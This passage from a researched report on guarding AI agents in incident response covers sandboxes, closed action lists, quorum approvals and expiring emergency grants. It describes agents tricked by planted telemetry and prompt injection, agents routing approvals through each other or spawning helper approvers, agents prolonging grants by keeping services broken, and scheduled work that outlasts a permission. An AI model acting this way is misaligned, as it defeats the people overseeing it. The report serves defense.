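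| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design plus sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is an operating-system feature that limits what the agent's commands can change, however the agent writes them. The text-checking gate stopped 64 attacks, the rest of the design stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 more. The sandbox produced about a quarter of the total improvement and stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. These shares depend on the order in which the defenses were added, since a sandbox added first would probably have stopped some of the attacks credited to the gate.

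The 7.7% is based on what the system would permit, not on what happened when an attack ran. For the sandbox, the benchmark relies on a behavioral model, a set of rules that predicts what the real sandbox would do. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, 5 (7.6%) had an effect.

The close match is mostly a coincidence. The behavioral model predicted that 3.0% of the same 66 attacks would succeed, and none of the attacks it expected to succeed did. Three of the five real successes deleted files inside the agent's own workspace. Another deleted a decoy file outside it, because the sandbox blocked outside deletions only on the drive that held the workspace.

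Jing provides better evidence that the sandbox works by testing the same attacks with it on and off. In 45 of the 88 valid pairs, the attack ran without the sandbox but failed with it, and in no pair did the attack run only with the sandbox on.

The sandbox also caused all the wrong denials. For example, the gate allowed agents to write to a temporary folder, but the sandbox didn't. The rate of wrong denials in the behavioral model was at first 20.4%, but Jing lowered it to 11.1% after finding that five of the eleven denials were read-only tasks that the real sandbox would allow. Matching the two sets of rules might remove many of the remaining six. Until the rules match, a company that copied this design could find one in nine legitimate commands failing during an outage.

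Jing also tested whether instructions alone were enough. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each received a prompt telling them to require approval before any dangerous action, and then judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

This figure probably makes the models look worse than they were. Jing's headline results count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that the agent might approve its own request. A model that followed the prompt by asking for approval therefore seems to count as having failed. If a person had answered those requests, fewer operations might have gone ahead. The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse, because even with the randomness setting at zero, the five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

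Some of the most useful findings concern faults in Jing's own system. In an early version, an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and have the executor run the new version. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact file and having the executor check the fingerprint again just before running the script. This raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. An agent could also use one approval twice until Jing made each approval valid for a single use.

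Another fault directly affects the loss limit. The system lost about 10% of entries when two processes wrote to its records at once, and 31% when eight did. If the payment company's gateway lost 31% of its entries, agents could make 17 or 18 restarts before it counted the permitted twelve. Making the processes take turns stopped the loss of entries, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

### A closed list of actions

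Much of the work in Jing's gate is determining what a command really does. A gateway can avoid this step by not accepting commands from the model at all.

In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built a system like this for security operations centers, where analysts respond to signs of an attack. The model can request only six kinds of action: block an internet address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script from a prepared template. It chooses the action and the target, and the control software writes the command. Before sending it, the software checks that the action is on the list, the target has the right format, and the command contains only approved programs and no suspicious characters.

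A separate proxy screens the text going into and out of the model. It is a verification measure, unlike the closed list, which works as a ceiling on the agent's authority. The proxy raised the share of attack texts caught from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. It increased the median time for a call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which at $2,000 a minute would add about $460 per call.

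In a live test, Koutidis and colleagues injected 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. In 36, both the action and the target were right. One was to kill a process, but the target wasn't a valid process number, so the format check would have rejected it. The other four were to block the attacker's address when the expected response was to disable a compromised account.

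None of the 41 actions ran, because the researchers had set the system to require manual approval. The test therefore shows more about what the model proposes than about what the controls stop. Those last four requests were all on the list and in the right format. They would have done little harm, because the address belonged to the attacker. But if planted text had led the model to block a partner bank's address, that request would have passed the same format check.

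### Permissions that follow the task

A closed list stays the same whatever the agent is doing. Iyer and Babu propose hiding each risky tool until the task calls for it and a trusted source has confirmed a fact that authorizes it. Until then, the agent can't call the tool, even if it reads planted instructions to do so. An agent that is only summarizing an email, for example, would never see the tool for sending one.

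The system first looks for the best route to the goal, meaning the one with the lowest score:

score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk of the steps

In the experiments, a plan's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. A low-risk step adds 0 to the risk, a medium-risk step adds 1 and a high-risk step adds 4. The operator chooses λ, and a higher value makes the system avoid risk more strongly. Suppose an agent could fix the payment service with one high-risk deletion, or with two low-risk steps and one medium-risk step. With λ at 0, the deletion scores 1 and the longer route scores 3, so the system picks the deletion. With λ at 2, the deletion scores 9 and the longer route scores 5, so it picks the longer route.

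Iyer and Babu tested the method on seven language models, with 240 attacks on each. When the system chose tools only by whether they helped reach the goal, 25% of attacks led to a risky call. When it also applied the risk rules, none did. The figures were identical for every model, which reflects the design of the benchmark, where 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that the method still needs testing on someone else's benchmark.

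In their test most relevant to spoofed expertise claims, attackers could forge the authorizing fact. The attackers' success rate rose from 0 to 25%, so the risk rules no longer gave any protection. If the deletion tool becomes available once someone confirms that the database is corrupt, the specialist must not be the one who confirms it. A test that no agent can influence would be a better source of confirmation, but the loss limit should apply even then.

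Parkinson and colleagues go further and propose charging agents for the authority they hold. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, for a limited time, up to a boundary set by its owner. Each extra permission uses up a budget, and agents can see the cost before they ask. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

cost = 1/(1 − p) × total weight of the extra permissions

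Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The term p measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination of capabilities. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the power to change things or send information out. An agent with one of these three has p = 1/3, so reading another public file uses 1.5 units of its budget a minute. If it also gets permission to write to a public project, it has two of the three, and reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Gaining the last one would make p equal to 1 and the rate infinite, so the system refuses it whatever the budget.

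This is a proposal with an illustrative simulation, not a tested system. The payment company can still use the forbidden combination as a test. An agent that reads logs outsiders can write, sees customers' payment records and can change the live service has all three properties. That is another reason to use separate agents for investigation and repair, although Parkinson and colleagues admit that their method can't track information once it passes to an unrelated agent.

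The budget is a poor substitute for a loss limit. It refills over time, so an attacker can hold more authority in total during a longer incident. It also measures how much authority an agent holds and for how long, not how much harm it can do. Parkinson and colleagues recommend banning permissions whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use.

### What narrow permissions can't do

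The company can't list every repair in advance. If the payment service fails because a disk is full, the fix may be to delete old temporary files. If nobody put that on the list, this simple repair has to wait, much as the crew at Cerro Grande did. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list focuses on containing an attack and leaves out more complex repairs, such as installing a patch or rolling back a configuration. They suggest a longer list or human approval for those.

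Routine permission cleanups can make the problem worse. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, which suggests companies could remove most permissions without anyone noticing on an ordinary day. But the failover permission might also go unused for a year, and an audit that removed it would prolong the next outage. Companies should mark the permissions needed only in emergencies before the audit begins.

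An agent can also use a narrow permission badly. The specialist may fail over to a standby copy that lacks the latest payments, or keep restarting a service that was about to recover. Iyer and Babu note that their method can't prevent an agent from misusing a tool after it has been legitimately authorized, or from choosing the wrong target. The gateway can reduce such mistakes with more exact rules, such as a list of addresses that agents may never block or a check on how far the standby copy has fallen behind. But it can't check whether a restart is the right response to a fault that nobody understands yet.

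Even a narrow permission can be too dangerous to give to one agent. For example, permission to delete the payments database covers only one operation on one resource, but its misuse could cost $5 million.

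## Requiring two or more approvers for irreversible actions

For an action this dangerous, the company can add a quorum rule, which makes the gateway wait until k of n eligible approvers agree. How much protection this adds depends mostly on whether the same trick would fool all of them.

### Setting up the rule

The policy's owner first chooses which actions need a quorum. A quorum is slow, so it makes sense only for irreversible actions, whose effects the company can't undo within an acceptable time and cost. On the payment company's list, the rebuild needs a quorum. A failover exceeds the loss limit, but the company can mostly reverse it, so one person's approval may be enough. Deleting backups and changing the gateway's rules or the list of approvers also need a quorum, because any of these could make a later deletion easier or permanent.

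The owner then sets k and n and names the approvers. The approvers have to be people, because the rebuild exceeds the $250,000 loss limit. The list should name people rather than accounts, because one engineer may have several accounts. No agent should be able to edit the list.

When the database specialist requests a rebuild at 02:00, the gateway does the following:

1. It writes out the exact command and ties every approval to the command's digital fingerprint, as Jing did with scripts.
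2. It excludes any approver who helped prepare the request.
3. It starts a holding action, a reversible step that limits damage while the request is pending.
4. It pages the remaining approvers separately. Each sees the command, what it would destroy, the age of the latest backup, and readings from a source the specialist can't write to. The specialist's diagnosis appears only after the approver has looked at the readings, and the other approvers' answers stay hidden.
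5. It runs the command once if k people agree. If the request expires first, the gateway drops it and lifts the holding action, unless a person extends it.

Here, the holding action could be to make the database read-only and copy it to storage that agents can't delete from. This should stop a damaged database from getting worse, though it doesn't restore payments. But on a healthy service, read-only mode would stop payments, and an attacker could cause that just by requesting a rebuild. If requests expire after 30 minutes, each false one could cost $60,000, at $2,000 a minute. The gateway should count that toward the loss limit, which would then allow at most four such requests.

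### Multi-party authorization at Google

Google (2024) describes applying a similar rule, which it calls multi-party authorization, to its own staff. An engineer who wants access to a production service must give a business reason and get approval from another authorized person. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency. The most critical services require a second person's approval even in an emergency.

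Engineers work through "safe proxies", programs that run only a defined set of commands. A harmless command, such as one that lists resource use, runs immediately. Turning down a service or deleting data needs approval. In a case study by Google, an administrator asks to stop a running job. The proxy logs the request, checks that the administrator belongs to the right group and waits for someone in a separate group of lead administrators to agree. It then runs the command and returns the result. The servers refuse administrative connections that bypass the proxy, except through emergency access.

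The proxies are part of a program called Zero Touch Prod, which requires every production change to go through automation, software checks or audited emergency access. Google estimates the program could have prevented or lessened about 13% of the outages it evaluated. The estimate covers the whole program, so approvals may account for only a small part of that 13%.

Google makes one exception, which lets an engineer acting alone get direct access to a machine if a fault locks everyone out, including the people who would approve the repair. Google stores the access keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. The payment company would need something similar if its approval system depended on the database that had failed.

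Barrett and colleagues warn that social pressure can defeat the rule, because an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independently audit a share of approvals. They also recommend narrow requests, because a person who approves one specific operation can predict the effects much better than one who approves general access.

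Under Google's rule, an engineer makes the request and another person approves it, so two people judge the action. When an AI agent makes the request, the company needs two human approvers to get the same protection, because one approval would provide only one person's judgment.

### How the size of the pool changes speed and safety

Suppose approvers respond independently, and each takes 6 minutes on average. Suppose also that the times are exponential, which means that someone who hasn't yet answered is always equally likely to answer in the next minute. With n people paged, the first answer takes 6/n minutes on average, the next takes another 6/(n − 1), and so on:

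average wait for k answers = 6 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

If approvers respond independently, with exponentially distributed response times averaging 6 minutes, getting approval from two named people takes 6 × (1/2 + 1) = 9 minutes on average, compared with 6 × (1/5 + 1/4) = 2.7 minutes if any two of five people can approve.

To estimate safety, suppose each approver approves 10% of bad requests and refuses 10% of good ones, again independently of the others. In this table, a refusal doesn't close a request, and the request runs if k people eventually approve it. The wait times are for requests that everyone approves.

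| Rule | Average wait | Bad requests that pass | Good requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 6 minutes | 10% | 10% |
| Two named approvers | 9 minutes | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 5 minutes | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any two of five | 2.7 minutes | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 4.7 minutes | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A second named approver cuts the share of bad requests that pass from 10% to 1%. Accepting approval from any two people in a pool of five raises that share to 8.1%, because five people form ten pairs, and a bad request passes if both members of any pair mistakenly approve it. The larger pool is more than three times as fast but loses about four-fifths of the protection the second approver added. For a rebuild that could do $5 million of harm, the expected loss from each bad request rises from $50,000 to about $407,000.

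The company can keep the speed and recover the protection by letting any refusal close the request. The first two answers then decide the outcome, so a bad request passes only 1% of the time and the wait is still 2.7 minutes. But 19% of good requests fail, the same share as with two named approvers. A refused request also has to stay closed until a person reopens it. Otherwise, the agent could keep resubmitting it until two careless people answered first.

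On every measure in the table, requiring approval from any three of five people looks better than requiring it from two named people. But the company then needs five people who understand the database and are willing to be woken at 02:00, and a small company may not have them.

Real response times are harder to model, because someone who hasn't answered after 20 minutes may be asleep with the phone off, and an outage that takes down the paging system delays everyone at once. The company's own paging records would give better figures than these.

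### Mistakes that approvers share

The low error rates in the table depend heavily on the approvers making their mistakes independently. Suppose a tenth of each person's 10% chance of error comes from a cause common to both, such as a dashboard that wrongly shows the database as corrupt. The common cause misleads both people 1% of the time, and each has a separate 9% chance of error otherwise:

chance that both wrongly agree ≈ 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09² ≈ 1.8%

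If two approvers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. That figure nearly doubles if they share a tenth of their errors, and rises to 5.2% if they share half. Adding approvers doesn't solve the problem. If all of them share a tenth of their errors, three named approvers would all be wrong about 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent, and no number of approvers could bring the figure below 1%.

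An attacker will look for the common cause, as the thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did on February 21, 2025. They took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI (2025) holds North Korea responsible. The money was in a "cold wallet", meant for secure storage, and at least three people had to sign to move it. The signers managed the wallet through a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}.

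According to Safe{Wallet}'s account in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers compromised one developer's laptop and hijacked login sessions to get past its multi-factor authentication. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what followed:

1. The attackers altered the code that the website sent to its users' browsers. The new code did nothing unless the user was one of Bybit's signers.
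2. When a signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the code substituted a different transaction just before the signature.
3. After the signature, the code restored the original details, so the next signer would also see a routine transfer on the website.
4. Once the transaction had three signatures, it replaced the program controlling the wallet with one that belonged to the attackers, who then emptied the wallet.

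The reconstruction partly relies on inference about what the signers saw, but The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators found the altered code on all the machines that had started and signed the transaction. If each signer had a separate 10% chance of falling for a trick, all three would fall for it one time in a thousand, but here a single altered website deceived all of them.

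The signers had another chance to notice, on the separate hardware devices they used to sign. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports an analyst's view that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details there. One field would have shown that the transaction could run outside code with the wallet's own authority, which a simple transfer doesn't do. Rivas and colleagues are more sympathetic, pointing out that the details were hard for a person to read and that Bybit had intentionally made a similar kind of transaction in January.

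A narrower permission might have prevented the theft. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed only ordinary transfers, so a wallet limited to those would not have needed the feature the attackers used. They also suggest a separate internal service that checks transactions against fixed rules.

The payment company's approvers could be vulnerable in the same way if they all read requests on one web page. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar weakness in large organizations, where approvers often all use the same kind of centrally managed computer. They suggest that the person requesting a very risky operation should also confirm it on a specially secured phone. This protects against an attacker who has compromised many of the computers, but not against a dishonest employee, so they recommend combining it with a second person's approval. A separate screen helps only if people can understand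 what it displays, as Bybit's hardware devices showed.

### Independent and primed checks

People can also lose their independence by talking to each other. Hospitals have studied this because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. They called a check independent if the nurses checked separately, and primed if one nurse shared information that might influence the other, such as by reading out the dose she expected her colleague to find.

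The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Kind of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.21, so they couldn't rule out a useful benefit or a slight harm. This is evidence against primed checks, but we can conclude little about independent checks because the nurses made only 36 of them.

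Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it, and errors were less likely in these cases (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps people are more attentive during a check they have chosen to make, or perhaps the nurses who chose to make one were more careful anyway. These explanations are hard to separate in an observational study. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, so a company could spend a lot of time on checks that bring no benefit.

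*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested nurses in a simulation. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks*, single nurses caught a dosing error 9% of the time, and pairs caught it 33% of the time. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. A second nurse helped, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the dosing error.

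A distinction in Pfeiffer (2020) may explain the gap. A check compares information from two sources, such as a label and a prescription. Finding that the prescription itself is wrong, as in the dosing error, takes critical thinking. The payment company's approvers have to do both. They can easily check that the command names the right database, but judging whether the database needs rebuilding is harder. A second signature may not add much unless both approvers investigate.

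A quorum also needs people to be available. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that nurses double-checked less when they were busy, when no colleague was free and during emergencies. A neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia retrained its staff and introduced a standard procedure, but the share of dose calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79.3% to 4.7%. The main explanations were that no second nurse was available and that staff didn't want to interrupt busy colleagues. But when an American children's hospital built a two-person check of infusion pumps into the pause that staff already made before a procedure, compliance rose from 0% to 90%, and the checks caught four programming errors without notable delays.

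An action gateway makes the check impossible to skip, so a shortage of approvers will cause delays rather than skipped checks. The shortage may also lead tired people to approve without looking. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second nurse work from the original order and see the first nurse's result only after finishing. The payment company's gateway hides the other approvers' answers for the same reason.

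Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act (2024) sets a two-person rule for one narrow use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a list of wanted people. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" seems to mean that the checks must be independent, and an AI agent can't be one of the two people.

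Article 14(5) doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. It also exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. It doesn't apply to an agent trying to delete a payments database, so the company has to decide how many approvers to require.

### Agents as approvers

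Agents used as approvers can answer in seconds at any hour, but two agents running the same model share any weaknesses from its training. A message that misleads one will probably mislead the other, so the 1% figure for two independent approvers doesn't apply to them.

Using two different models may not help much if both read the same log. Planted telemetry fooled GPT-4o in 96% of Pasquini and colleagues' trials and GPT-4.1 in 84%. If both models had judged the same requests and failed at those rates, both would have accepted the false diagnosis in at least 80% of cases, since GPT-4o would have rejected it in only 4% and GPT-4.1 in 16%. An agent reviewing a rebuild therefore needs different evidence as well as a different model. For example, it could run its own integrity test on the database instead of reading the log.

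Agents can also approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Suppose the gateway lets any agent approve a request that a different agent filed. The specialist can't approve its own request, so it asks the coordinator to file one and then approves it. The gateway records the coordinator as the requester and the specialist as the approver, but only the specialist has judged whether the deletion is right. An agent that can start other agents can do this even more easily by starting a helper and instructing it to approve.

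All of this can happen without a malicious agent. An agent trying to finish a repair may treat the refusal as another error message to work around.

The gateway can block these routes by recording where each request began and refusing approvals from the originating agent, every agent that passed the request on, and any helpers those agents started. Google's separation of requesters from approvers is a simpler defense, provided that no account belongs to both groups. Neither method detects less direct influence, such as when the approving agent reads incident notes that the specialist wrote.

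This is another reason not to count agents toward k. They can still review a request and object, which might save a tired engineer from a mistake. But if an agent's objection could block the rebuild, a compromised agent could prolong the outage, so people should be able to overrule the objection.

Requiring human approvers fails if an agent can act in their name. For example, an agent that can use an engineer's browser might be able to press the approval button. Approvals should come from a device that no agent can control.

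### Beanstalk and borrowed votes

A quorum's protection also depends on who is eligible to approve. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, let its holders vote on changes and had an apparently demanding rule for emergencies. Halborn's *Explained*, an account of the April 2022 attack on the project, describes a function called emergencyCommit that let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect after 24 hours instead of going through the standard process.

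The attacker deposited some of Beanstalk's tokens, submitted malicious proposals and waited 24 hours. The attacker then took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the loan at over a billion dollars. It gave the attacker a two-thirds majority, which they used to pass a proposal that handed over the project's assets. The votes existed only for that one transaction, but the software accepted them because it counted voting power at that instant.

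Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports the theft of about $77 million in users' assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. The developers temporarily shut off voting and paused the project.

As Veridise points out, the software followed its rules exactly. Other holders had 24 hours to examine the proposals, but the attacker borrowed votes only after that wait had ended. Anyone judging the danger by the attacker's existing votes would have underestimated it.

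An agent that can start other agents has an easy equivalent of the flash loan. If new agents could approve requests, it could create as many approvers as it needed. The gateway should therefore accept approvals only from a list of approvers fixed before the incident. Changes to the list should also need a quorum and take effect only after the incident is over.

The company should also be wary of copying Beanstalk's emergency shortcut, since attackers can cause emergencies.

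## Granting emergency permissions that expire

Attackers can cause emergencies, but companies also have real ones, and some repairs need steps that nobody thought to permit in advance. Many organizations handle this with break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind glass. This lets someone in an emergency take access that the normal rules would refuse, but they have to justify it afterwards.

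Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, observed that designers of security systems try to reduce the risks of allowing access but rarely consider the risks of refusing it. Povey proposed an "optimistic" system, which lets users go ahead and relies on auditing and recovery to deal with misuse. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians need to be able to bypass them in an emergency. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, use the term "break-glass" for Google's audited emergency access.

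The optimistic approach relies on later review to deter misuse, which works better on people than on agents. Knowing they could lose their jobs when someone reads the log will stop most nurses from opening a neighbor's medical record. That threat won't reliably stop an agent that is mistaken or under an attacker's control, so an emergency grant for an agent needs firm limits from the start.

### The terms of a grant

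Suppose the payments database is short of memory and disk space. The repair may involve stopping stuck queries, deleting temporary files and changing memory settings, none of which the database specialist may ordinarily do. The company could write a grant in advance and have the gateway issue it when needed. These terms are invented, as before:

| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Test payments from outside the company's network fail for three minutes, and no agent had changed the service in the 30 minutes before the failures began |
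| Scope | Stop queries, delete files in one temporary folder and change memory settings, on the main payments database only |
| Duration | 60 minutes |
| End condition | Test payments succeed for ten minutes, or an engineer ends the grant |
| Who may renew | The on-call engineer |
| Cap on renewals | Two, for a total of three hours |
| Revocation | The gateway withdraws the permission automatically |
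| Review | An engineer reads the full record on the next working day |
| Loss limit | $100,000 for the whole grant, including renewals |

Nobody approves the first hour, so everything the specialist does under the grant also counts toward the incident's $250,000 loss limit. The grant lets the specialist perform more operations, but it doesn't raise that limit.

The trigger is hard to get right because the requesting agent must not be able to produce it. An alert based on logs is unsuitable because outsiders can write to the logs. Test payments are better, but the specialist could make them fail by restarting every copy of the service at once, so the trigger also requires 30 minutes without any change by an agent. An attacker could still take the service down from outside, perhaps by flooding it with traffic. That outage would be real, but it wouldn't be evidence that the specialist's diagnosis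 was right.

Commercial services leave much of this to the customer. Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager can give chosen responders emergency access without approval, and can require them to write a justification. The justification helps with later review, but an agent can write one as easily for a bad request as for a good one. Google Cloud also suggests that agents could approve requests automatically by validating tickets in the customer's IT support system, but a requesting agent that can open tickets can supply the evidence for its own request.

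An emergency permission's scope should name particular systems and operations. In one Google Cloud example, a company gives members of an emergency group the Compute Admin role, which covers far more than any single repair needs. Privileged Access Manager lets requesters ask for a narrower scope, but an agent under an attacker's control has no reason to do so, so the policy's owner should set the scope beforehand. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design for health records that puts the approved scope and period into a signed token and has a separate controller enforce them. If an agent altered the token to widen its scope, the signature would no longer match.

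### Choosing the duration from past incidents

The company can base the duration on how long past responders would have needed the permission. It should measure from the moment they first needed it to the last time they used it, since an incident often stays open well after the repair. Suppose 20 past incidents give these times, in minutes:

4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26, 31, 38, 50, 85, 240

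The average is about 31 minutes, but that is a poor guide because one incident accounts for more than a third of the total. It is more useful to try several durations on the same incidents. This table assumes that each renewal lasts as long as the original grant and that nothing ends a grant early:

| Duration | Incidents with no renewal | Renewals across all 20 | Unneeded access per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
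| 15 minutes | 11 | 31 | 7 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 12 | 17 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 18 | 4 | 41 minutes |
| 240 minutes | 20 | 0 | 209 minutes |

A renewal costs $12,000 if it takes six minutes and the repair stops during the wait. Cutting the duration from 60 minutes to 30 adds eight renewals, an average of $4,800 per incident, and removes 24 minutes of unneeded access per incident. Extending it from 60 minutes to 240 saves $2,400 per incident but adds 168 minutes of unneeded access. An hour looks like a reasonable compromise. If the specialist could request a renewal ten minutes early, it would usually avoid the wait, and a 30-minute grant might then be better.

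Twenty incidents are too few to estimate how often very long ones happen. Agents may also work faster than the people who handled those incidents, so the company should repeat the calculation once it has records of agents using the grant.

Most grants should end before the hour is up, because the gateway withdraws the permission once test payments have succeeded for ten minutes. The specialist shouldn't be able to decide whether the incident is over, but it could prolong the grant by keeping the service broken. The cap on renewals limits how long it can do this.

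With two renewals, the grant lasts long enough for 19 of the 20 past incidents. In the 240-minute incident, it would run out an hour before the repair was finished, and a different engineer would have to review the case and decide whether to issue a new grant. That delay could be expensive, but after three hours without success there is a good chance the diagnosis is wrong.

Ending emergency access shouldn't depend on someone remembering to revoke it. In Google Cloud, a role can carry an expiry condition that ends the access automatically, although the expired entry stays in the policy until someone removes it. Rules that deny access don't support time conditions, so a company can't write a one-hour exemption for a responder into the rule itself. It can instead exempt a group and give the responder a membership that expires.

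### A loss limit for the grant

Expiry limits how long an agent holds a permission, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. If the grant covered deletion and deleting the database took two seconds, the specialist could destroy it in the first minute, whether the grant lasted 15 minutes or 60. A short grant does help against an attacker who takes over the specialist at a random moment, because the permission is less likely to be active. It helps much less against an attacker who caused the incident and is ready when the grant begins.

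The grant therefore needs its own loss limit. The gateway keeps a running total of the harm that actions under the grant could do, as it does for the whole incident, and blocks any action that would take the total above $100,000. If a change to the memory settings could do $25,000 of harm, the specialist can make four. A renewal adds time but doesn't reset the total, because otherwise two renewals would raise the limit to $300,000. Deleting the database is outside the grant's scope and would exceed its limit, so it still needs a quorum.

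### When exceptions become routine

An expiring permission is permanent in practice if its holder can replace it at any time. Google Cloud, for example, lets a company give users a role that creates short-lived credentials for a more powerful account, and users can create a new credential whenever they like. Google Cloud says that this arrangement still makes unintended changes less likely. That is a reasonable benefit for a careful person, but it would hardly slow down a compromised agent. The payment company should count every new grant in the same incident as a renewal, so that the specialist can't let one grant lapse and trigger another.

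Emergency access can also become a normal way of working. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. Staff used the exception mechanism so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered its use exceptional. According to Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, that study found that about 45% of users had used the mechanism and that about half of some 100,000 patient records had been opened through it. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons recorded in it were standard phrases or were useless to a reviewer.

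Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, found similar weaknesses at four hospital trusts in 2014. According to its report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, the software accepted any word or character as a reason for exceptional access. All four trusts had procedures requiring routine log checks, but none checked logs systematically on its own initiative. The few checks they made were mostly at patients' request, and the auditors thought that whether a trust discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance. At one trust, an employee who used the exception also opened the record to other staff for 24 hours. The audit doesn't report how often staff used exceptional access.

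*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a 2025 review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, reports that nurses often used the cabinets' override, which skips the pharmacist's check, when there was no emergency. Inconvenience may be part of the reason. One study in the review suggested that problems such as queues encouraged workarounds, and another recommended writing prescriptions promptly to reduce the need for overrides.

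If the payment company's specialist needs an emergency grant for full disks every month, engineers should likewise fix the storage problem or rate the cleanup and add it to the ordinary list of permissions. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the hospital log were a useful starting point for such changes.

Later review also works only if exceptions are rare. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that one American health system collected more than 4 million records in a week, covering all access and not only emergencies. At a minute per record, reading them would take nearly 1,700 people working 40 hours each. The paper proposes software that looks for an explanation of each access and leaves people to examine those it can't explain. Without such help, an engineer could read everything the specialist did in one three-hour grant, but probably couldn't keep up with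 fifty grants a week.

### Effects that outlast the grant

Suppose the specialist's grant ends at 03:00, but at 02:30 the specialist schedules a job to delete old records at 04:00. Unless something checks the job again, it will run an hour after the permission expires. The specialist could also have created a database account, whose password would keep working until someone removed the account.

The simplest defense is to not let an emergency grant include the power to create accounts, issue credentials, change permissions or schedule work. If a repair needs a temporary credential, that credential should expire no later than the grant. The gateway should also list everything the specialist created or left running, so that it can suspend those items when the grant ends and an engineer can decide which to keep. Suspending them automatically carries some risk, because the repaired service might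 depend on one.

These precautions still leave actions that the specialist requested before the grant ended and that haven't yet run.

### Checking permission at the moment of the change

Permission can lapse after an agent checks it but before the action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that reads an approval to deploy some software, prepares the request, and sends it after the owner has withdrawn the approval. The service confirms that the software and its destination haven't changed and deploys it, even though the approval is gone.

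Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all the faults. In 12 of the advisories, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments, and OpenClaw let an approval for one machine start a run on another. In the other five, the product relied on an approval after conditions had changed. OpenClaw would run an approved script after someone had rewritten its contents, and would carry out a queued action after the policy had become stricter. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection can't show how often such failures happen.

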